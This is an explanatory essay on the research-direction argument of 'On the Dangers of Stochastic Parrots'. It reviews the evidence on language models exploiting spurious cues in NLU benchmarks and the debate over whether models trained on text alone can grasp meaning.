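# The "Down the Garden Path" Argument in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots": Benchmarks, Understanding and Misdirected Research

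## What the section argues

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is about the risks of building ever larger language models, which are systems that predict text. Most of the paper covers energy use, biased training data and the harm that machine-written text can do. Its fifth section, "Down the Garden Path", is about the direction of research. Bender and colleagues end the section with a question: if a very large model can handle the forms of language well enough to "cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding", have researchers learned anything about how to build a machine that understands, or have they "been led down the garden path" (misled by easy and agreeable steps)?

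Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who worked at Google while writing the paper, share first authorship. A dispute at Google over the paper ended with Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell no longer at the company. The dispute brought the paper far more readers than such work usually gets, but the argument about research does not depend on that history. In the slides for a later lecture, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) described the paper as a survey and position paper with no new experiments. Its argument about research therefore relies on studies by other people and on one earlier theoretical paper by Bender.

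### Language models and the tests they beat

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the term "language model" for a system trained to predict pieces of text from the text before or around them. Natural language understanding (NLU) is both the goal of getting machines to grasp what text means and the family of tasks researchers use to pursue it. The section is about what happened when researchers applied language models to those tasks, and its main example is Google's BERT.

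In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained their model in two stages. First they took about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, picked 15 percent of the word pieces at random, hid most of these, and trained the model to recover the originals from the context on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence really followed another in the source. Neither task required labelling by hand. The second stage was fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on examples of one task. For each task, the team added a small output layer and adjusted all of the model's parameters on labelled examples. Fine-tuning took so little computation that anyone with the first-stage model could reproduce any result in the paper within an hour on one of Google's specialized cloud processors, or within a few hours on a graphics chip.

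Devlin and colleagues used benchmarks to show that the method worked. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that together represent some task or ability, and that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. A leaderboard is the resulting public ranking, and the system at the top is the "state of the art".

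The best known of these benchmarks is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it from nine existing natural language understanding tasks because they wanted systems that could process language in a way not tied to a single task, genre or dataset. One of the tasks is natural language inference (NLI), deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They deliberately included some tasks with only a few thousand training examples, to favor models that could apply general knowledge of the language over models that had to learn each task from scratch. This design made a high GLUE score look like evidence of a broader ability than skill at the nine tasks.

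Devlin and colleagues also tested BERT on two versions of SQuAD and on SWAG. In SQuAD, a system must find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, and the later version adds questions that the passage does not answer. In SWAG, a system must pick the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. BERT took the top score on all of these tests. The human score for GLUE in the table comes from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), in which crowdworkers received brief instructions and twenty examples for each task. Devlin and colleagues reported the other figures.

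| Benchmark | Best earlier system | BERT | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (average score) | 72.8 | 80.5 | 87.1 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1, overlap with the right answer) | 91.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 78.0 | 83.1 | 89.5 |
| SWAG (percent correct) | 78.0 | 86.3 | 85.0 for an expert, 88.0 for five annotations |

In 2018, "beating the tests" mostly meant outscoring other systems. BERT passed the human score outright only on the first version of SQuAD. But the gap with humans was closing fast. Nangia and Bowman put the best GLUE average at 83.9 in May 2019, up from 70.0 when the benchmark appeared about a year before, and judged the remaining room for improvement quite limited. GLUE's creators released a successor, SuperGLUE, that same year. Bender and colleagues refer to this cycle when they write of tasks "bulldozed" by language models and the effort that then goes into making new ones.

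"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gauges the scale of that effort by estimating that about 26 percent of papers sampled from three main conferences of the field (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) since 2018 cite the BERT paper. Citation is a loose measure, because a paper may cite BERT in passing or use it for a purpose unrelated to leaderboards. The footnote that gives the estimate also doesn't describe the sample. The estimate does show that a single model became a common reference point for the field in little more than two years.

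### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Language models owe their high scores on NLU benchmarks to spurious cues, features of the test items that predict the right answer without bearing on the skill the test is meant to measure.
2. Models that learn from form alone, the observable marks of language, have no access to meaning, which is the relation of those marks to something outside language.
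3. Beating the tests therefore does not bring general language understanding any closer.
4. The effort of beating the tests, and of writing new ones, has an opportunity cost: what researchers could have achieved with the same effort spent on something else.

Conclusion: the field has misdirected its research.

The order here is a reconstruction. In the paper itself, the opportunity cost comes near the start, followed by BERT's results and the two grounds for denying that the models understand. The paper then briefly covers the three options that the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones saw for anyone using a language model, before addressing what researchers have learned from the tests.

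"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does not present all of these steps with the same confidence. It states categorically that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models perform these tasks, and that careful changes to the test data can show this. It is equally firm that the models lack access to meaning, and it presents the opportunity cost as a fact about how people spent their time. But it says only that whether the work has brought understanding closer is "far from clear", then asks its closing question, and it describes misdirected effort as a "risk". Its mildest claim, and the only inference it marks with a "therefore", is that people should be careful in how they describe what the models can do, since the models learn only from form.

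The paper thus does not call benchmark research a waste, though Bender's own view was close to that. In a 2021 podcast interview, Gradient Dissent's *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*, she predicted that language models would remain useful as components but said that "they are not a step towards general-purpose language understanding". In the 2022 lecture slides, the point is again phrased as a question: are researchers actually learning about machine language understanding?

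An objection to one of the premises may not affect the others, so how they relate matters for the rebuttals. The claim about cues is an empirical one about particular datasets and models, and a better dataset or model could make it false. The claim about meaning is theoretical, and if it is right it holds for every model that learns from text alone, even one that scores highly on a test without flaws. Neither claim implies the other. A model could pass a test by form alone without exploiting any flaw peculiar to that test, since much of what is systematic in language, such as word order, shows up in form. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" relies on this wider idea in its introduction, which says that language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form".

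The step to the third premise is looser. If a model passes a test of understanding without understanding anything, researchers at least learn that the test does not measure what its makers intended, which is useful to anyone trying to build a better one. Such a test lacks what is usually called construct validity. Raji and colleagues, including Bender, made construct validity the center of their criticism of GLUE later in 2021; the garden-path section makes a related complaint without the term. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" exempts "BERTology", the study of what BERT and its relatives learn about linguistic structure, and describes it as interesting. The paper's doubts are about building language technology, and the race for scores in particular.

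The section's example and its closing question also concern models of different sizes. The results it describes come from BERT, which has 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The closing question is about a model with "hundreds of billions", which fits GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion, about five hundred times as many as BERT. Because the question is conditional, the section does not need to show that GPT-3 passed its tests by the same means as BERT. But the flat denial of understanding covers language models in general, and for the larger ones it has to rest mainly on the theoretical premise.

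### The studies behind it

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* cites three works to support its denial that language models understand language. For the spurious cues, it cites Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao's 2019 study of how neural networks handle arguments, and a 2020 paper by Ronan Le Bras and colleagues on filtering biased items out of datasets. For the claim about meaning, it cites *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller. Bender's 2022 slides list only these three works.

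Readers often connect the argument with HANS, a test that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They built it to find out whether NLI models rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that "the lawyer thanked the judge" follows from "the judge thanked the lawyer" because the two sentences share all their words. BERT did very poorly on it. The result was two years old by then and would have suited the section well, but neither the section nor the paper's reference list mentions it. The link is indirect, through Bender and Koller's 2020 paper, which discusses the HANS result alongside Niven and Kao's as a sign that BERT's scores owed more to artifacts in the data than to a grasp of meaning. HANS is therefore part of the argument's background, and it is fair to bring it into the debate, as long as it isn't presented as evidence the section cited.

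### What the authors would have researchers do

Bender and colleagues divide the opportunity cost into two parts. The first is time that researchers did not spend applying "meaning capturing approaches" to tasks that depend on meaning. The section names no such approach, so it is hard to judge how much the field gave up. The second is time not spent on more effective ways of building technology from datasets that are small enough for people to curate carefully and available in more languages. Here they are more specific, citing research on how unevenly language technology serves the world's languages and the work of Masakhane, a participatory machine translation project for African languages that does not depend on terabytes of text. In the Gradient Dissent interview, Bender added that smaller research groups and companies also lose out. If success depends mainly on size, only those with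 enormous datasets can achieve it, and the field loses whatever the others might have tried.

In the paper's seventh section, the authors propose a remedy, "a re-alignment of research goals". They say too much effort has gone into larger models, larger training sets and higher scores on leaderboards whose tasks are often artificial. They expect more from "understanding how machines are achieving the tasks in question", and from studying how the systems will fit into the social settings where people use them. They also ask researchers to treat their time as a valuable resource and to plan before they build. They suggest the pre-mortem, an exercise borrowed from business in which a team imagines its project has failed, works backwards to the causes and considers alternatives to the plan. They note that this kind of evaluation would consider a system's worst cases as well as its average score.

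The authors do not call for giving up language models or benchmarks. They accept that large models may prove necessary for some purposes, such as speech recognition, and ask how to limit the harm if so. Bender told the interviewer that the problem with benchmarks is how people use them. Bender thinks a benchmark can serve as a sanity check or a head-to-head comparison, but researchers who want to know how to build the next system also need to look at which inputs the current one gets wrong, and why.

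## Did the scores come from spurious cues?

Bender and colleagues cite two studies on spurious cues. The one on arguments is better evidence of how BERT got its score, though it covers only one small dataset.

### A test of arguments

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned BERT for the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item has a claim, a reason for the claim and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the piece of knowledge, usually unstated, that lets the reason support the claim. If the reason is that it is raining and the claim is that you should take an umbrella, the warrant might be that it is bad to get wet. The system has to pick the right warrant over an alternative which, combined with the same reason, supports the opposite claim. One item, slightly reworded, is:

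- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- Reason: Nobody has to use Google.
- Warrant: Other search engines do not redirect to Google.
- Alternative: Every other search engine redirects to Google.

Solving this by reasoning requires knowing that Google is a search engine, and how consumer choice and redirection bear on monopoly. In a 2018 competition on the task, only one entrant scored above 60 percent, where guessing gives 50. BERT had just 1,210 training items, yet the best of its twenty runs scored 77 percent. People without training scored about 80 percent. Nobody had supplied BERT with the knowledge the task seems to need, so Niven and Kao looked for another explanation.

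They began by counting words. A word's coverage is the share of all items in which it appears in only one of the two warrants. Its productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant containing it is the right one. Because there are two options, a word is a useful cue if its productivity is above 0.5. The strongest cue was "not", with a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64. A system that always picks the warrant containing "not" can therefore use this rule on 64 percent of the items, and will be right on 61 percent of those.

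BERT must have used more than that rule to score 77 percent. A system that followed the rule and guessed on the remaining items would get about 57 percent of the whole dataset right (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5). It would do worse on the test items, where the productivity of "not" is only 0.52. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in other common words, such as "is" and "do", and in pairs such as "will not". They also found that BERT depended less on "not" than simpler models did, which suggests it had learned when to ignore the word.

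Niven and Kao withheld parts of each item to catch cues they had not thought of. BERT's best run with the warrants alone scored 71 percent, although there is no argument to assess without a claim or a reason. Adding the reason raised the best score to 75 percent, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71 and get 77 percent, BERT's best score on the full items, so they conclude that cues account for the entire score. The sum is rough, because the gains need not add up and the extra text made BERT worse in the median run. But their conclusion hardly depends on this sum. A model that never sees the claim cannot judge which warrant supports it, and BERT came within two points of its best score without the claim.

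The last experiment is the most convincing. Niven and Kao added a mirrored copy of every item, with the claim negated. The alternative supports the opposite claim, so it becomes the right answer in the copy. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, for example, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. A system that ignores the claim will choose the same warrant both times and get only one right. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50 percent on the mirrored set and reached 53 percent at best.

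Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This is hard to dispute for BERT as they trained it, but it leaves open whether BERT could have learned more from better data. Training on mirrored items lifted BERT above chance, but Niven and Kao attribute this to other cues in how words in the claims pair with words in the warrants. The task was also not among the benchmarks that had made BERT famous, so Bender and colleagues need their second study for those.

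### Filtering out the easy items

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues wanted to remove cues without guessing what they were. Their program, AFLite, uses adversarial filtering, which removes from a dataset the items that a chosen model can easily predict.

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small sample of the dataset, set that sample aside, and use the model to turn every other item into a list of numbers.
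2. Split these items at random many times over. For each split, train a simple classifier on one part and let it predict the answers to the rest.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Delete a batch of the most predictable items and return to step 2. Stop when few items remain above a set level of predictability, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

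The reasoning is that an item probably contains a giveaway if a simple classifier keeps getting it right. Le Bras and colleagues first tried the program on artificial data in which they had planted cues, and it removed many of the items that had them. They then filtered SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. This cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, scored 92.6 percent on the original development set (the items researchers use to check a model before the final test) and 62.6 percent after filtering. The smaller training set explains little of the fall, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3 percent after training on a random 92,000 pairs. On two GLUE datasets, RoBERTa's score fell from above 90 percent to 66.2 percent on one and 77.7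 percent on the other after filtering.

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel R. Bowman, a New York University researcher who helped create both SNLI and GLUE, objects to these results. He singles out the garden-path section, saying that it misdescribes filtering as a careful way to remove spurious cues. He argues that someone can always build a test on which an imperfect model scores zero by collecting items it gets wrong, and that similar models will also do badly on that test, however able they are. Because annotators often disagree on matters of judgment, one could also build a test on which a careful person scores zero. Bowman grants that AFLite avoids the extreme case because it filters with weak classifiers, but says that it can still distort absolute scores by any amount.

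Le Bras and colleagues' own figures support this. RoBERTa scored 78.9, 71.4 or 62.6 percent on filtered SNLI, depending on which of three models had supplied the numbers in step 1. A score that varies by 16 points with the choice of filter can't measure how much RoBERTa understands. Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1 to 77.8 percent, and Le Bras and colleagues accept that the program may have removed questions that were simply easy.

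Another of their results does not depend on the filter. They trained a version of RoBERTa on only the second sentence of each SNLI pair, so it could not judge whether that sentence followed from the first. It still scored 72.0 percent on the unfiltered data, where guessing would give about a third, so SNLI was full of spurious cues before anyone filtered it. The full model needed the first sentence to score a further 20 points, but that gain does not show whether it used the sentence well.

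Bowman's objection also doesn't apply to Niven and Kao's result. They mirrored every item by the same rule, whether BERT had got it right or wrong, so they didn't use any model's results to choose the test. The garden-path section cites both studies for the same claim, which would have been better supported by Niven and Kao alone.

### Three shortcuts in grammar

The HANS test has the same advantage, and because researchers have kept using it on newer models, it is the best available record of whether the problem went away. McCoy and colleagues suspected that natural language inference models follow three rules of thumb. Each rule treats the second sentence as true whenever its words appear in the first in a certain way.

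| Rule of thumb | The second sentence follows if it ... | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not mean that the doctor paid the actor |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken string of words from the first | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not mean that the actor danced |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not mean that the artist slept |

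The test set contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. In half of them the second sentence follows from the first, as the rules predict, and in the other half it doesn't. A model that relies on the rules should score near 100 percent on the first half and near zero on the second. BERT, after fine-tuning on the inference dataset MultiNLI, came close to this pattern. It got 0 percent right on pairs that only swap subject and object, but did better on a few other kinds, with 49 percent on clauses that begin with "if". Crowdworkers averaged 76 percent and linguists 97 percent. The crowdworkers did about equally well on both halves, so people's mistakes seem to have had a different cause.

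McCoy and colleagues attribute BERT's failure mostly to its training data. MultiNLI has 2,158 examples that fit the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it, so a model that learns the rule makes few errors on those examples. Earlier work had shown that BERT can match verbs to their subjects, so it probably had the grammatical information but had not learned to use it here. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS. When they left some kinds of sentence out of the added pairs, BERT sometimes, but not always, applied what it had learned to the missing kinds. These results fit the claim that BERT's scores owed much to cues, but they also show that different training could reduce the failure.

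### What happened with later models

Bowman also complains that studies exposing a model's weaknesses tend to appear years after the model, and that readers then compare the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones. Of ten papers analyzing language models that Bowman sampled from a 2021 conference, none covered a model released after summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT. On one test of commonsense reasoning, for example, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model of similar design, scored 96 percent. The complaint applies to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which came out in 2021 and drew its evidence from models of 2018 and 2019.

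Newer models did do much better on examples where the lexical overlap rule fails. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI and tested them on the HANS pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer. After one pass through the training data, the smaller version of BERT got 3.6 percent of these pairs right. The larger version of RoBERTa, after six passes, got 92.4 percent. RoBERTa also stayed accurate on the pairs where the rule works, so it had not just switched to answering "no".

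Over the same range of models, accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items rose only from 83.8 to 89.3 percent. One can therefore tell very little from an ordinary score about which rule a model has learned. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) had already found, using HANS, that models with similar test scores can differ widely in how they generalize. This supports the complaint about leaderboards, but it also means that a leaderboard can hide real progress.

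Bandel and colleagues studied only one of the three rules, however, and models followed the other two more often. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on pairs where each rule fails. The RoBERTa figures are from Le Bras and colleagues. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 pairs of each kind, with eight worked examples in the prompt. The last two rows are from *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024).

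| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on SNLI | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on filtered SNLI | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002), eight examples | 98 | 86 | 88 |
| GPT-4, eight examples | 94 | 48 | 49 |
| GPT-4, eight examples with written reasoning | 92 | 46 | 35 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 100 | 73.5 | 80 |
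| Llama 2 Chat 70B, three examples | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

The two RoBERTa rows support filtering. The model trained on the filtered data did better on all three kinds of pair, even though it had seen only a third as many examples. Neither model was used to select the test, so Bowman's objection doesn't apply to this comparison. The result suggests that filtering did remove cues, though it may have removed other things too.

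GPT-4's results are harder to interpret, because a single HANS score is a poor guide to what a prompted model can do. With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-4 did no better than guessing on two of the three kinds, but with no examples, in Yuan and colleagues' version of the test, it got most of them right. Asking it to write out its reasoning made it worse in Mueller and colleagues' study, while in Yuan and colleagues' it helped on one kind and hurt on another. The older GPT-3.5's lead over GPT-4 is also somewhat misleading, because GPT-3.5 was more inclined to answer "no" and got only 72 percent right on the pairs where the second sentence does follow, against 97 percent for GPT-4. Prompting had mattered just as much for an earlier large model. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that this 530-billion-parameter model scored 51.6 percent on HANS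 with no examples and 73.2 percent with several.

Yuan and colleagues also tried a cruder test, adding a true statement with a negative word, such as "and green is not red", to the second sentence of ordinary inference items. The addition doesn't change the right answer, but GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 85.6 to 54.3 percent. Niven and Kao had found a similar problem in BERT five years before, and "not" was one of the words responsible.

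### The evidence in 2026

All of these models are now old. HANS scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find, and scores on the mirrored argument items are even scarcer. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 52.3 percent on HANS for Google's Gemma 3 1B, which is close to guessing. That is a small model, so its score doesn't show that far larger and more capable models do as badly.

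The habit Bowman described continues. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says it is well documented that models reach high scores through spurious correlations, and the first works it cites for this are the HANS paper and one from 2020.

Recent evidence on larger models is mixed. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were better at drawing inferences from metaphors when the two sentences shared more words, and suggests that this overlap may explain their strong results. But the evidence is a correlation, and sentences that share many words may be easier. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested whether models can judge if a conclusion follows from its premises regardless of whether it is believable, a cue that often misleads people. Six models scored above 95 percent, including Gemini 2.5 Flash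 at 99.6, while the weakest, Llama 3.2 1B, scored near chance. The best models could therefore set believability aside, at least on this task.

Other researchers plant a cue during training and see whether the model picks it up. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses for invented patients. Some of the training cases included an early suggestion from someone else, which was right 70 percent of the time. The model then scored 65.8 percent on new cases without a suggestion and 37.0 percent on the same cases with a misleading one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, disguised the answer to each math problem as the problem's index number. A small model learned to exploit this during training and did badly when the number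 was removed or wrong. These experiments show that current training methods can still teach shortcuts when the data contain them, but not how much such shortcuts contribute to the headline scores of today's best models.

A model can learn a shortcut that its accuracy score doesn't reveal. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, a model that can use tools, on 500 factual questions suited to web search and 500 math problems suited to running code. In one version of the training data, they added a meaningless tag that looked like a web index label to all the factual questions. They then added the tag to school math problems, where searching the web doesn't help. The agent searched on 40.1 percent of them, compared with 0.9 percent of the same problems without the tag. Its accuracy barely changed, at 83.0 percent with the tag and 84.4 percent without.

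## Can a model trained on text understand it?

Bender and colleagues' other reason for denying that language models understand language is that the models learn from form alone. Better data that removes a spurious cue, or a newer model that ignores it, would not answer this objection. The garden-path section states the objection only briefly, but Bender's earlier paper with Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, gives the reasoning behind it.

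### From form to meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) use "language model" for any system trained only to predict strings of text. They claim that such training "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

1. A language pairs forms with meanings. Form includes bytes and movements of the mouth as well as marks on a page. Meaning is, more exactly, a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke.
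2. To understand an expression is to recover i from e.
3. Communicative intents are about something outside language. A person who says "Open the window!" has a window in mind.
4. The training text contains only the expressions.
5. The expressions alone do not carry enough information to reconstruct the intents. The model therefore cannot learn M.

Bender and Koller draw the same conclusion about conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant from one use to the next. In their argument, "outside language" includes physical objects, bank accounts, computer file systems and worlds that exist only in a speaker's head.

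In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, an essay hostile to the stochastic-parrots paper, Gyges calls the argument circular because it defines meaning as outside language, which guarantees that text does not contain it. This criticism is fair for the first four steps. But the fifth adds the claim that no learner could work out the missing half of the pairs from the half it has, which could turn out to be false. Bender and Koller themselves describe text as a projection of what people meant into linguistic form. A projection carries some information about its source, and the dispute is largely about how much information text carries about meaning.

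Bender and Koller cite studies in which Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learning English picked up Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from a broadcast. They conclude that children need other people to learn a language, and in particular moments when child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. These studies are good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about a machine that is trained on billions of words and learns in another way.

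### The octopus and the catapult

The best-known part of the paper is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

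This may work while A only wants company, because small talk only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B's attempt went. O doesn't know which things "rope" and "coconut" refer to. O can only recall how B replied to similarly worded messages and send "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept that reply, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for help making them into a weapon. O can't help, and A would discover the deception if the bear didn't kill A first.

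Bender and Koller use the story both to make a point about what understanding is and to predict behavior. They write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", and that its use of language will eventually diverge from that of someone who can connect words to the world. They think more text would not help, because people always have new things to say and O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that the only alternative to understanding is memorizing replies, but a learner that picks up general rules doesn't need to memorize every reply.

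They also tried the bear prompt on GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. When they asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", none of its five attempts gave eight. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

### An exemption for fine-tuned models

Bender and Koller say their argument does not apply to a system that uses a language model as one component and then trains on a task such as reading comprehension. This exception matters a good deal for the garden-path section. An inference dataset contains more than form, because each pair of sentences comes with a label for how they are related, and a good enough learner might pick up some aspects of meaning from the labels.

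BERT got its GLUE scores through this kind of fine-tuning, so the theoretical argument does not establish that the model lacked understanding in the results the garden-path section describes. That claim rests on the cue experiments, which Bender and Koller also cite as a reason for caution when they discuss the exemption for such training. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" repeats their conclusion about form and meaning but leaves out the exemption.

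The argument applies more directly to a model such as GPT-3, which can attempt a task from a prompt without fine-tuning. But Bender and Koller were less categorical even about such models than "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was later. They discuss how ending a prompt with "tl;dr", an internet abbreviation that introduces a summary, can get a model to summarize the preceding text. They say that, depending on one's perspective, the model has either found a reliable pattern without understanding the text or received a signal that goes beyond pure form.

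### A translator without meaning

Bowman accepts the core of the argument and calls the proof "straightforward and convincing". If meaning is the relation between language and some reality outside it, a system whose only contact with the world is through language has no access to meaning. But the proof holds only under some of the definitions of meaning that language researchers use, and it doesn't by itself let us predict how well a model will do on tasks that take place entirely in language.

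Bowman's example is a hypothetical translation system that has a rich, structured internal model of the world and uses it to interpret each sentence before translating it. If the system built that model from text alone, then under Bender and Koller's definition it still translates without reference to meaning. Most people would find that an odd description of a system that identifies who did what to whom before producing a translation.

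Bender and Koller had recognized a version of this problem. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. The alternative was to accept that accurate translation does not require understanding, which they called a perhaps surprising consequence of their argument.

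That second option protects the argument but makes it much less useful to the garden-path section. If a system with "no access to meaning" can translate, summarize and draw inferences as well as a person, researchers learn little from that phrase about what their methods can achieve. The claim that beating the tests brings general language understanding no closer holds only if the lack of meaning shows up somewhere in behavior. Bowman's reading is also more modest than the original argument, since Bender and Koller predicted failures in conversations carried on entirely by telegraph.

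"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" goes further, saying in its best-known passage that text from a language model is not grounded in "any model of the world". Bowman's translator has such a model, so the 2020 argument could be entirely right and this sentence wrong. Settling this takes evidence about what is inside language models. Salvaggio (2026), in a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the passage, suggests that a language model can have a model of the closed world of its training text but no access to the state of our world. That position is defensible, but it concedes much of what the sentence denies. Salvaggio also questions the passage's claim that the text reflects no model of the reader's state of mind, because companies use human ratings to adjust their systems to an imagined reader.

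### Meaning as a web of relations

The main rival view is that meaning, or a good part of it, lies in the relations among expressions. In the distributional tradition in linguistics, the words that tend to appear near a word help make up its meaning. On functional accounts, an expression's meaning depends on the part it plays in inference and action. Gyges argues that Bender and Koller's conclusion does not follow under either kind of theory, because training text is full of these relations.

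Abstract concepts are the best case for the view that a model trained on text can understand it. Gyges writes, "No one learns group theory by touching a symmetry." Most people likewise learn what habeas corpus is through words, and someone who can say what follows from the principle, when it applies and what would violate it understands it as well as most lawyers do. Much writing is also about other writing, as in legal commentary, literary criticism and translation, so what its sentences refer to is itself text.

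Bender and Koller answer that people who learn from words already have a language that connects to the world. They cite the philosopher Stevan Harnad's point that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more Chinese. They also grant that the numbers inside a neural network capture which words are similar, but call this a weak reflection of meaning. Their reply is persuasive for words such as "coconut", because a model could be trained on everything people have written about coconuts and still be unable to pick one out on a beach. It is much less persuasive for arithmetic or computer code, where the subject is itself a system of symbols and manipulating them correctly is most of what understanding could require.

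Research on models' internal representations bears on the harder case. Gyges cites a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues, who found that networks trained on text and networks trained on images represent things in similar ways, and that the similarity increases with model size and the amount of data. This is evidence against the fifth step of the argument, or at least against a strong version of it, because it suggests that text preserves much of the structure of what people write about. Gyges takes it to falsify the description of language models as stitching forms together "haphazardly". But similar structure does not amount to reference. A text-trained network may place "coconut" correctly relative to "palm" and "rope" without anything that ties the word to the fruit, though a learner that already had this structure might need only a few pictures to connect the words to things.

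Language models can also fall short under other definitions of understanding. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) distinguishes three views of understanding, which treat it as a mapping from form to meaning, as reliability, or as representation. It defends the third view and rejects Bender and Koller's strict barrier between people and machines. It still concludes that saying models "understand" is generally a misuse of the word, because the gap between them and people is so large, and it doubts that making the same models bigger is a feasible way to close that gap.

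In *Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture*, Underwood draws on the humanities to reject the premise that language models are devoid of meaning. Historians find meaning in genres, nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins, many of which never had a single author with a clear purpose, and Underwood sees language models as models of culture in this collective sense. Underwood makes a good case that a model's output can mean something, but does not try to show that the model understands it, and grants that models do not yet represent goals of their own or another person's state of mind. Bender and Koller could accept most of this, since in their story A also makes sense of O's messages.

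### When the octopus can answer

By 2023 some models could handle the requests that were supposed to expose the octopus. Gyges points out that models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult. This is not quite a fair test of the story, because A's device was new and O had heard only two people talk, while the web has plenty of instructions for catapults. A better example comes from researchers who asked an early version of GPT-4, reportedly trained on text alone, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid, with the laptop flat on top of them, then the bottle, and the nail on the bottle cap. Few people can have written about that pile. One good answer is little evidence of how reliable the model was, but O should not be able to produce such an answer however long it listens.

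The prediction about arithmetic has proved the least accurate. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post that sorts the claims people make under the "parrot" label, calls the prediction a favorite example of skeptics having to change their criteria after models met them.

Bender and Koller's defenders can correctly reply that today's systems are not "pure" language models. Developers train current models on images as well as text, and reward them for code that runs, proofs that a checker accepts and answers that people rate highly. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) uses the same fact against the defenders, arguing that the parrot label described models trained only to predict text, which are nothing like the ones people now use.

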